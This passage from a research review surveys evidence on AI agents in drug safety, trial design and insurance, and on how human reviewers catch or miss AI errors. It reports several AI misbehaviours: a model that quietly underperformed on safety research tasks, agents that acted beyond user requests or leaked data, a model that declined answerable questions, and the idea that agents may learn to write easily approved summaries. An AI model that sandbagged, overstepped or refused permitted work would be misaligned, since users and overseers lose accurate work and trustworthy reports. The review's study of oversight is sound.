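Once a medicine is on sale, doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and someone must judge whether the drug was the likely cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million such reports in 2025. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes four agents built to help with this judgment. One searches the literature, one checks the drug's label, one classifies the event as an observable sign or a symptom that only the patient can feel, and one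 assesses the case. The assessment follows the Naranjo scale, which adds up points from ten questions to rate the drug's role as doubtful, possible, probable or definite.

The test covered 1,562 pairs of a drug and an event, taken from 215 reports. The verdict matched the expert reference for 79.4% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.59. Agreement was perfect on six of the ten questions, but five of those results are weak evidence of accuracy because every answer scored zero. The hardest question was whether something other than the drug could have caused the event. Agreement on that question was 85.4%, but kappa was only 0.27. Of the 685 pairs that experts rated possible, the agents' evidence led to a verdict of doubtful for 195, which a company would miss if it set doubtful reports aside.

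The agents wrote rationales, which a junior assessor turned into scores. The same assessor had apparently also drafted the expert reference, which a senior expert reviewed. This double role could inflate the agreement between the scores and the reference. A single report supplied 371 of the pairs. Only ten pairs were probable and none were definite, so the test gives almost no evidence about strong cases.

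### Trial designs

Jin, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design*, gave GPT-4-Turbo the title, summary, condition and treatment of 20 trials and asked it to design the rest. Two clinical experts compared the results with the designs in a public trial registry. The model's designs matched the registered ones on 88% of recruitment items and 93% of treatment arms (what each group of patients receives), but on only 55% of eligibility criteria and 53% of outcome measures.

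Part of this gap arises because some categories required more judgement than others. "Recruitment" covered only the participants' sex and age, and the prompt already named the treatment. Eligibility criteria and outcome measures involved harder decisions, such as which other illnesses should exclude a patient and when to measure an effect. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, because competent teams can design the same trial differently, and the experts rated the model's designs about as safe and clinically accurate as the originals. But the eligibility scoring didn't penalise omissions. It measured the share of the model's criteria that matched the registry, so leaving out an exclusion for patients with kidney failure, for example, would not lower the score.

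*Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which models did better on treatment arms than on outcome measures. When models predicted from the protocol whether a trial would finish or stop early, they scored 50–55% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. An agent that judges whether a trial is feasible probably needs evidence from outside the protocol, such as the sites' past enrolment.

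*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) uses a reference closer to real work, a set of 11,913 revisions to eligibility criteria from the amended protocols of 5,735 trials. It pairs each revision with the original criteria and the documented evidence for the change. A model's revision can be compared with the sponsor's, although the sponsor's choice was not necessarily the best one.

### Regulatory documents

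Companies that want to sell a generic drug must show the FDA how it compares with the original, and the agency's assessors consult long drug labels to check. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with these assessors to build *FDARxBench*, a set of 17,223 questions about 700 labels. Ten models given a full label averaged 53% on factual questions and 40% on questions that required information from two sections. When given only the relevant passages, they scored 78–82% and 65–82% respectively, so much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence. GPT-5.2 declined almost all the questions that couldn't be answered from the label, but it also declined a fifth of the factual questions that could. The models were answering single questions, not working as agents, but an agent that declined answerable questions as often would send reviewers many cases that didn't need review.

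In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used document-drafting software to summarise laboratory and animal studies for two applications to start human trials. The team came from the drug company Takeda and from Weave, which sells the software. The FDA had already cleared both applications with summaries that people wrote. The software produced each set of first drafts in under four hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours for a writer. That saving of about 97% excludes the time a writer would need to finish the drafts.

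One assessor gave the drafts 70% and 78% of the available points. The team reports no critical errors, but every draft omitted a mandatory analysis of the dose formulation, which is a critical error under the team's own definition. The drafts were also three to five times as long as summaries by experts, which makes a missing item harder to notice.

### Right answers by wrong paths

Most of these scores depend on the final answer, which can be right for the wrong reasons. In the test by Lopez and colleagues, the two assessments reached the same verdict for 79.4% of pairs but the same point total for only 71.6%, so about 120 pairs had matching verdicts but different totals. Totals can also match because two disagreements cancel out.

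In a task from Dsouza and colleagues, an agent must decide whether an applicant counts as a small business. It has to find the applicant's industry code in the 2022 classification, convert it to the 2012 version, look up whether the limit is based on staff or revenue, and ask the underwriter for that figure. If the agent skipped the conversion and read the wrong limit, it would probably still answer "yes" correctly for a firm with four employees, but it could be wrong about a firm near the threshold. A test made up mostly of tiny firms might therefore not reveal the mistake.

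Explanations and citations partly show how an agent reached its answer, but they are hard to grade. Richardson and colleagues measured how similar each system's explanation was to the reference explanation, and the agentic workflow scored highest. They caution that similar meaning does not guarantee correctness. For example, an explanation could closely resemble the reference and still contain the wrong floor area. Xiong and colleagues found that models often cited passages other than the reference ones, but some of those citations may have been valid because labels repeat facts in several places. Properly checking how an agent reached its answer requires examining its intermediate steps, which should be done during validation before release.

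An agent can also do less than it can without making an obvious error. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. The finding did not concern insurance or medicines, but a fraud check that stopped early could look the same as one that found nothing. Reviewers therefore need to test the agent on some cases with known answers as well as review its output.

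### The same case, run again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can handle the same file differently from one run to the next. Dsouza and colleagues measured this with pass^k, which counts a task as passed only if the agent gets it right in all k runs. Over four runs, correctness fell by roughly 20% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest of the 13 models they tested.

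If an agent had an independent 90% chance of success on every task, it would get 66% of tasks right in all four of four attempts. If it always failed on the same 10% of tasks, that figure would stay at 90%. The measured drop lies between these extremes, which suggests that some tasks are consistently hard and others depend partly on luck. An insurer can send a known type of hard case to a person. Random failures are harder to handle, because two applicants with identical files could get different decisions, and an average score does not show how often that would happen.

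An agent can give consistent answers and still be wrong. In 58–66% of product recommendation cases, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products that the fictional insurer did not sell, even though they could consult its guidelines. The products are common elsewhere in the industry, so a reviewer might well find the recommendations plausible.

### Artificial cases, disputed labels and older models

Testers know the right answer to an artificial case because whoever wrote the case decided it. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that real underwriting can involve hundreds of variables, old computer systems and conflicting documents. Roy and Singh treat their results as an upper limit on performance in production, and did not measure whether the policies would have made or lost money.

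Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Richardson and colleagues used equal numbers of each type of application. If 90% of an insurer's applications met every rule and the rest were spread evenly over the other four types, the same accuracy on each type would raise the agentic workflow's overall accuracy from 86.5% to about 98%, and the single prompt's from 77.6% to about 94%.

People also disagree about what counts as correct. When annotators for Xiong and colleagues judged 15 answers to questions that needed two sections of a label, pairs of annotators agreed between 50% and 88% of the time. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) cites one evaluation in which two human reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart, and another in which changing the AI judge moved the pass rates of three of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points. By comparison, the critic in Roy and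 Singh's study added four points. Comparing two systems within one study, under the same judge, is therefore much safer than comparing scores from different studies.

Many of the models are out of date, including GPT-4-Turbo in the trial design study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the critic study. Newer ones would probably do better on the same tasks. The top score on the archived leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SnorkelUnderwrite* is 91%. The best model scores 30.5% on the benchmark's successor, where models must use incomplete evidence from several places to make decisions that an auditor can check.

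## Experiments with people who review AI decisions

Researchers have measured how well people catch errors in AI output, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment with claims handlers, underwriters or drug-safety assessors. The closest evidence comes from studies of bankers, doctors, law students and users of AI agents.

### Hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory AI (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and participants earned more for picking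 applicants who had done well. About a third of participants decided alone, another third received recommendations from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored both.

The researchers warned people using the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men, as the AI did. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality.

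Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A bank that tracked only its override rate would have seen reviewers reject almost half of these recommendations, but its decisions would still have become less favorable to women.

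Lending resembles underwriting, but these participants saw six characteristics instead of a file, and only a few euros were at stake. In follow-up sessions, 13 participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

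### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can plant more clear-cut errors in medical trials. In Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors with error-free advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI.

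The average understates the effect of each error because both groups had correct advice on the three unaltered cases. If the whole gap arose in the three altered cases, wrong advice lowered scores on those by about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows how wrong advice affected scores but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed them mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3%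 and 45.5%.

A trial in lung pathology looks much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports on 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The AI helped them correct 477 wrong diagnoses, and accuracy fell in only 32. The two findings are compatible because the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice, while the pathology figures cover every case. If the AI is seldom wrong, reviewers can be bad at catching its errors and still do little damage overall.

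Diagnosis is fairly similar to judging whether a drug caused a side effect, since both require weighing rival explanations. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, a plan for a review of research on that task, notes that assessors mostly rely on clinical judgement, alone or with a tool such as the Naranjo scale. Researchers who wanted to plant errors in such cases would first need experts to agree on the right answers.

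### Checking a file against rules

In the experiment closest to insurance claims handling, law students checked debt cases. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first confirm that the papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with about 55 pages per case. The students checked dates, balances and addresses against seven requirements. A random half also saw an AI's recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting quotes highlighted in the original documents.

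Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. These mistakes were the system's own rather than planted, which makes the result more realistic. The AI helped mainly by reducing false alarms. Students with the AI wrongly rejected 9% of sound cases for a serious defect, compared with 18% without it. They detected nine out of 11 serious defects, only one more than without it. They also caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 11 without the AI.

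Checking a policy, an invoice and a date of loss is similar to the work in these experiments, but the results provide little evidence about judgement calls such as how long a pipe had been leaking.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who use agents often have to approve actions one at a time, and an action can look harmless when the harm lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, so the reviewer has to know where the file came from to see the problem. An insurer's agent could make the same mistake by attaching a claimant's medical notes to a repair estimate.

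Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 actions, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
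| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from extra information. Stating the combined effect may have helped too, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Where the violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either screen. Fuller screens also led people to block more harmless actions. By the review inequality, the fullest screen produces fewer total errors than the barest only if more than about 16% of the agent's actions are unsafe. Below that rate, the fullest screen is worth using only if an unsafe action does more harm than a needless refusal, as a wrong payment often would.

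In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these excess actions. When a model approved some actions and referred the rest to people, they blocked 54%. People who wrote their own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance blocked about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about.

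The comparison was not fully randomized, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. Some of the excess was also harmless. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a rule that has a person review payments above AUD 5,000 protects an insurer only if that person is willing to refuse some of them.

Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts has similar limits. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills, and varied how much they took part in planning and execution. Users could repair flawed plans and correct errors along the way, but wrong plans that looked plausible misled them. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse.

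Automatic checks can also create false confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed a check, or contained a silent defect that passed the checks, and the order varied between participants. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. A claim file with every field complete but the wrong version of the policy would pose the same problem, though claims work is very different from coding.

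### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Newer results with language models are mixed. In the debt study, students with AI scored slightly higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, although the differences may be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

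Firms plan to send people the cases where the AI is unsure, and the least encouraging result concerns these cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's two best answers made them more accurate where the AI was right but did not meaningfully help where it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. An insurer could try the same approach by asking a claims handler "When did the leak start?" instead of "Do you agree with this refusal?"

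### How agents may weaken their reviewers

All these experiments test people at a single point in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing agents makes people worse at reviewing them over time. Once an agent does the work, its reviewer has fewer occasions to gather evidence or weigh alternatives, so the skills needed to spot a mistake fade. Reviewers who cannot keep up rely on surface signs, such as fluent writing or a passed test. If developers treat the resulting approvals as proof of good work and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

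The first part of this argument dates from 1983, when Bainbridge described how automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. The part about training is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from tasks such as writing essays with AI.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan. This difference is real, but it doesn't prove that claims handlers will lose their skills. Testing that would require assessing the same handlers before and after months of work with an agent. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated to AI agents caught about as many defects as people who seldom did,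 which is weak evidence against a rapid decline.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. This should prevent anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, and it leaves a record that auditors can study. Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A firm could therefore let its reviewers go first and still benefit from AI.

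Deciding independently takes time, because the handler does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. It would be more practical to require independent decisions only for refusals, large payments and a random sample of the rest. The handler would also have to work from the original file, because the agent's summary would reveal most of its conclusion.

### Explanations and citations

Researchers have tested explanations more than most remedies, with disappointing results. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. In another experiment, by Umerenkov and colleagues, written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

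Citations can also lead reviewers to accept incorrect AI answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI help. When they judged that a cited source supported the AI's answer, they adopted 77% of correct recommendations that differed from their own view, compared with 34% otherwise. But they also resisted only 35% of incorrect recommendations, compared with 92% otherwise. The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

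Citations may have worked better for the law students because a highlighted line in a contract can settle whether a date appears there, while a genuine medical article can support a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient. Worledge and colleagues did not test the same advice without quotes, so they cannot show how much the quotes contributed. For insurance claims, a link to the exact policy clause seems better than a paragraph defending the decision, provided the handler also checks for exclusions the agent didn't cite.

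### Training and warnings

All 44 doctors in the trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but wrong advice still misled them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Knowledge of the task may protect reviewers from errors more than knowledge of AI does. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects compared with 17% for beginners, though that comparison included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. If the pattern holds, experienced handlers would make better reviewers than new staff with a certificate in AI.

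Warnings about particular cases have done better in a trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. A randomly assigned group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. If the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could be green on a wrong answer and make the doctor less careful.

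### Planted errors

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues argue that organisations should make drills with planted errors standard practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn the results into performance scores.

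It is unclear whether regular drills keep people alert, so the case for planting errors is stronger as a way to measure how well people review than as a way to improve it. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the effect of one visible failure fades quickly. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Either the feedback or the extra practice may have caused this.

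### Rotation, breaks and incentives

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers between tasks, enforcing breaks and having people regularly do the work without AI. They also want firms to drop targets that reward volume, and to keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review. These ideas draw on research into fatigue and automation, but none of the experiments above tests them on people who review agents. An insurer could cheaply test rotation by introducing it in randomly chosen teams for a few months and comparing how many planted errors those teams and the others catch.

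### What short experiments miss

The law students worked for one four-hour session, and Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes. Neither was long enough for approval to become routine, so evidence on long-term habituation has to come from records of real work. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

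Errors are also far more common in experiments than in practice. Half the recommendations were wrong for the doctors who received altered advice, as were 12 of the 40 later mammogram ratings. The best systems that help pharmacists check pills are more than 98% accurate, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*. Reviewers who see an error once a week may have less reason to keep looking than those who see one every few minutes, so experiments could well overstate how often people would catch a good agent's errors. They could also understate it, because participants often did unfamiliar work and could not phone a customer or ask a colleague.

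The experiments also leave out pressure from employers. Worledge and colleagues allowed ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four. Participants in the hiring and lending experiment could overrule the AI without explaining themselves to a manager. A handler has a good reason to approve the AI's decision if approving takes one click and every override must be justified in writing.

Studies of AI in actual use have done little to fill these gaps. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of such systems, none of which reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

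## Records of AI agents and their reviewers at work

Logs of real work record what the same people did week after week, so they can show whether people check an agent's output less carefully after months of approving it. The most detailed published logs come from software development, where coding agents came into use early and public websites record each review.

On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a person or an agent proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request. Reviewers can approve it, ask for changes or comment, and someone in charge of the project then merges the change or rejects it. This resembles an approval gate, except that many projects merge changes nobody has reviewed.

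### 400 reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often and the rest did not change.

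They also divided each person's reviews into ten equal parts, in order, and pooled the results. The gap between the first and last tenths is larger:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

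Comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. These times include waiting in the queue, so the increase does not mean that people spent longer reading.

Approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% of reviews in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

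### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for why approval rates rose. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that agents' work deserved approval more often. They may have had too much to review and so approved more of it. Or approval may have become a habit, with less inspection. Yu and colleagues favour habit under a growing workload, mainly because the people who approved more also commented less. Comments fell by about one for every two reviews among reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points, but did not fall among those whose approval rate barely changed.

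This evidence is weaker than it looks, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the main agents in the study all received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the passing of time did, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for every reviewer. The size of pull requests stayed flat, so later changes were not simply shorter, but they may still have been better. As for workload, longer waits suggest a backlog, but waiting time and approval were barely correlated.

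A follow-up study of the same reviewers also makes habit a less certain explanation. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but called it small. They found no sign that comments had become lazier. Late comments were about as long as early ones, as varied in vocabulary, as specific in referring to the code and as likely to request something. Reviewers who had stopped paying attention would probably have written vaguer comments. The reviewers may still have read some pull requests carefully and approved others with little scrutiny.

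### Whether the approved code was worse

Neither paper measures code quality over time, which would help to settle the question. If a claims handler corrects half as many errors as before, the agent may have improved or the handler may be missing more of them, and a log of corrections looks the same in both cases.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used the same collection of pull requests to follow agents' code after people merged it, looking for later changes that fixed a fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The same agent usually wrote the fix.

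Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that agents' changes were not generally reversed more often than people's. Over 90 days, developers reversed 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the rate for people. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages on later edits to the same file, so some reversals may have undone a different change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked that each fix addressed the original change, which makes their measure more reliable, but they found only 74 agent changes and 95 human changes with such a fix in the period they compared.

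By June, reviewers were approving agents' code about ten percentage points more often than people's. Neither set of results suggests that agents' code in general deserved the higher approval rate, though Codex's may have. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), which examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, also concludes that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. None of these studies compares the changes a reviewer approved early with those the same reviewer approved late. If the later ones needed more fixes, habit would be the better explanation.

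### Who did the reviewing

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents had no recorded review. Of the pull requests with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other AI systems, so about 16% of the total had a recorded review by a person.

In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers looked at the two at nearly the same rate, about 30% of those from agents and 31% of those from other people. About a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work. A manager who counted every comment as a review would overstate how much independent checking took place.

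The human who checks an agent's work is often the one who asked for it, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). That person is a second reader if the agent counts as the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool. An underwriter who gives an agent a file and then approves its recommendation is in the same position. An insurer that requires two people to agree on a large risk would have to decide whether the agent counts as one of them.

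*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asks by default for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

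Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, from being in the loop to being on the loop. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But the technology news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the rate almost doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

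The logs don't show whether the new style catches as many errors. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third of them, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

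Agents can get better results even as people intervene less. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by a language model, doubled. The agent stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments. The underwriting agents that Richardson and colleagues tested sometimes carried on when they should have stopped.

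People who know the work seem better able to recover when an agent runs into trouble. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time when the user appeared to be an expert in the task, and 4% of the time when the user appeared to be a novice. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript and counted correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, so the method may explain some of the link between the two.

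### What agents can now change

The harm from a missed error depends on what the agent can do. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions of agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering.

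*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined 177,436 tools that developers released for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein used a language model to separate tools that read or analyse data from "action" tools, which change something in an outside system, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads.

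The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The shorter summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* shows a rise from 46 to over 1,200, but its count ends a month earlier. Imsirovic quoted the summary's figures to US insurance regulators, according to the NAIC minutes.

These numbers describe what agents could do more than what they did. A download doesn't show that an agent made a payment, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers. The method also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool in it. Payment servers grew about 34-fold and the total number of tools about 36-fold over the same period, so payments seem to have grown in line with the whole market. Many of the payment tools handle cryptocurrency. The study leaves out private tools, which are probably what an insurer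 would use to connect an agent to its claims system. It gives regulators a reason to ask insurers which agents can move money, though it doesn't identify those agents.

### What an override rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The override rate is therefore about 7%, excluding actions for which users had already turned the prompts off. The rate alone is not enough to judge whether 7% is good or bad.

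The override rate combines them into a single number:

d × e + f × (1 − e).

Very different reviewers can therefore have the same rate. Each of these overrides 70 decisions in 1,000:

| | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, weak agent | 100 | 61 | 9 | 48 |
| Over-cautious reviewer, good agent | 20 | 12 | 58 | 66 |
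| Reviewer who rejects at random, weak agent | 100 | 7 | 63 | 156 |

An approval logged only as "approved by user" also does not show what the person understood, so an uninformed approval looks the same as a careful one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often such approvals are harmless.

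The override rate is more useful when a firm knows more about the cases. If an insurer assigns claims to handlers at random, the agent's error rate should be about the same for each handler, so a large difference between their override rates must come from the handlers. If the override rate changes suddenly after a software update, the firm has reason to investigate. To learn which handler is right, a second person must rework a sample of claims from the original files without seeing the first decision. The sample must include approved claims because they contain the missed errors.

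Recording the reason for each override also helps distinguish agent errors from other changes. A handler may change a payment because the agent misread the policy, but also because the customer sent a new invoice or the insurer wants to make a goodwill payment.

### The gap in insurers' and medicines companies' records

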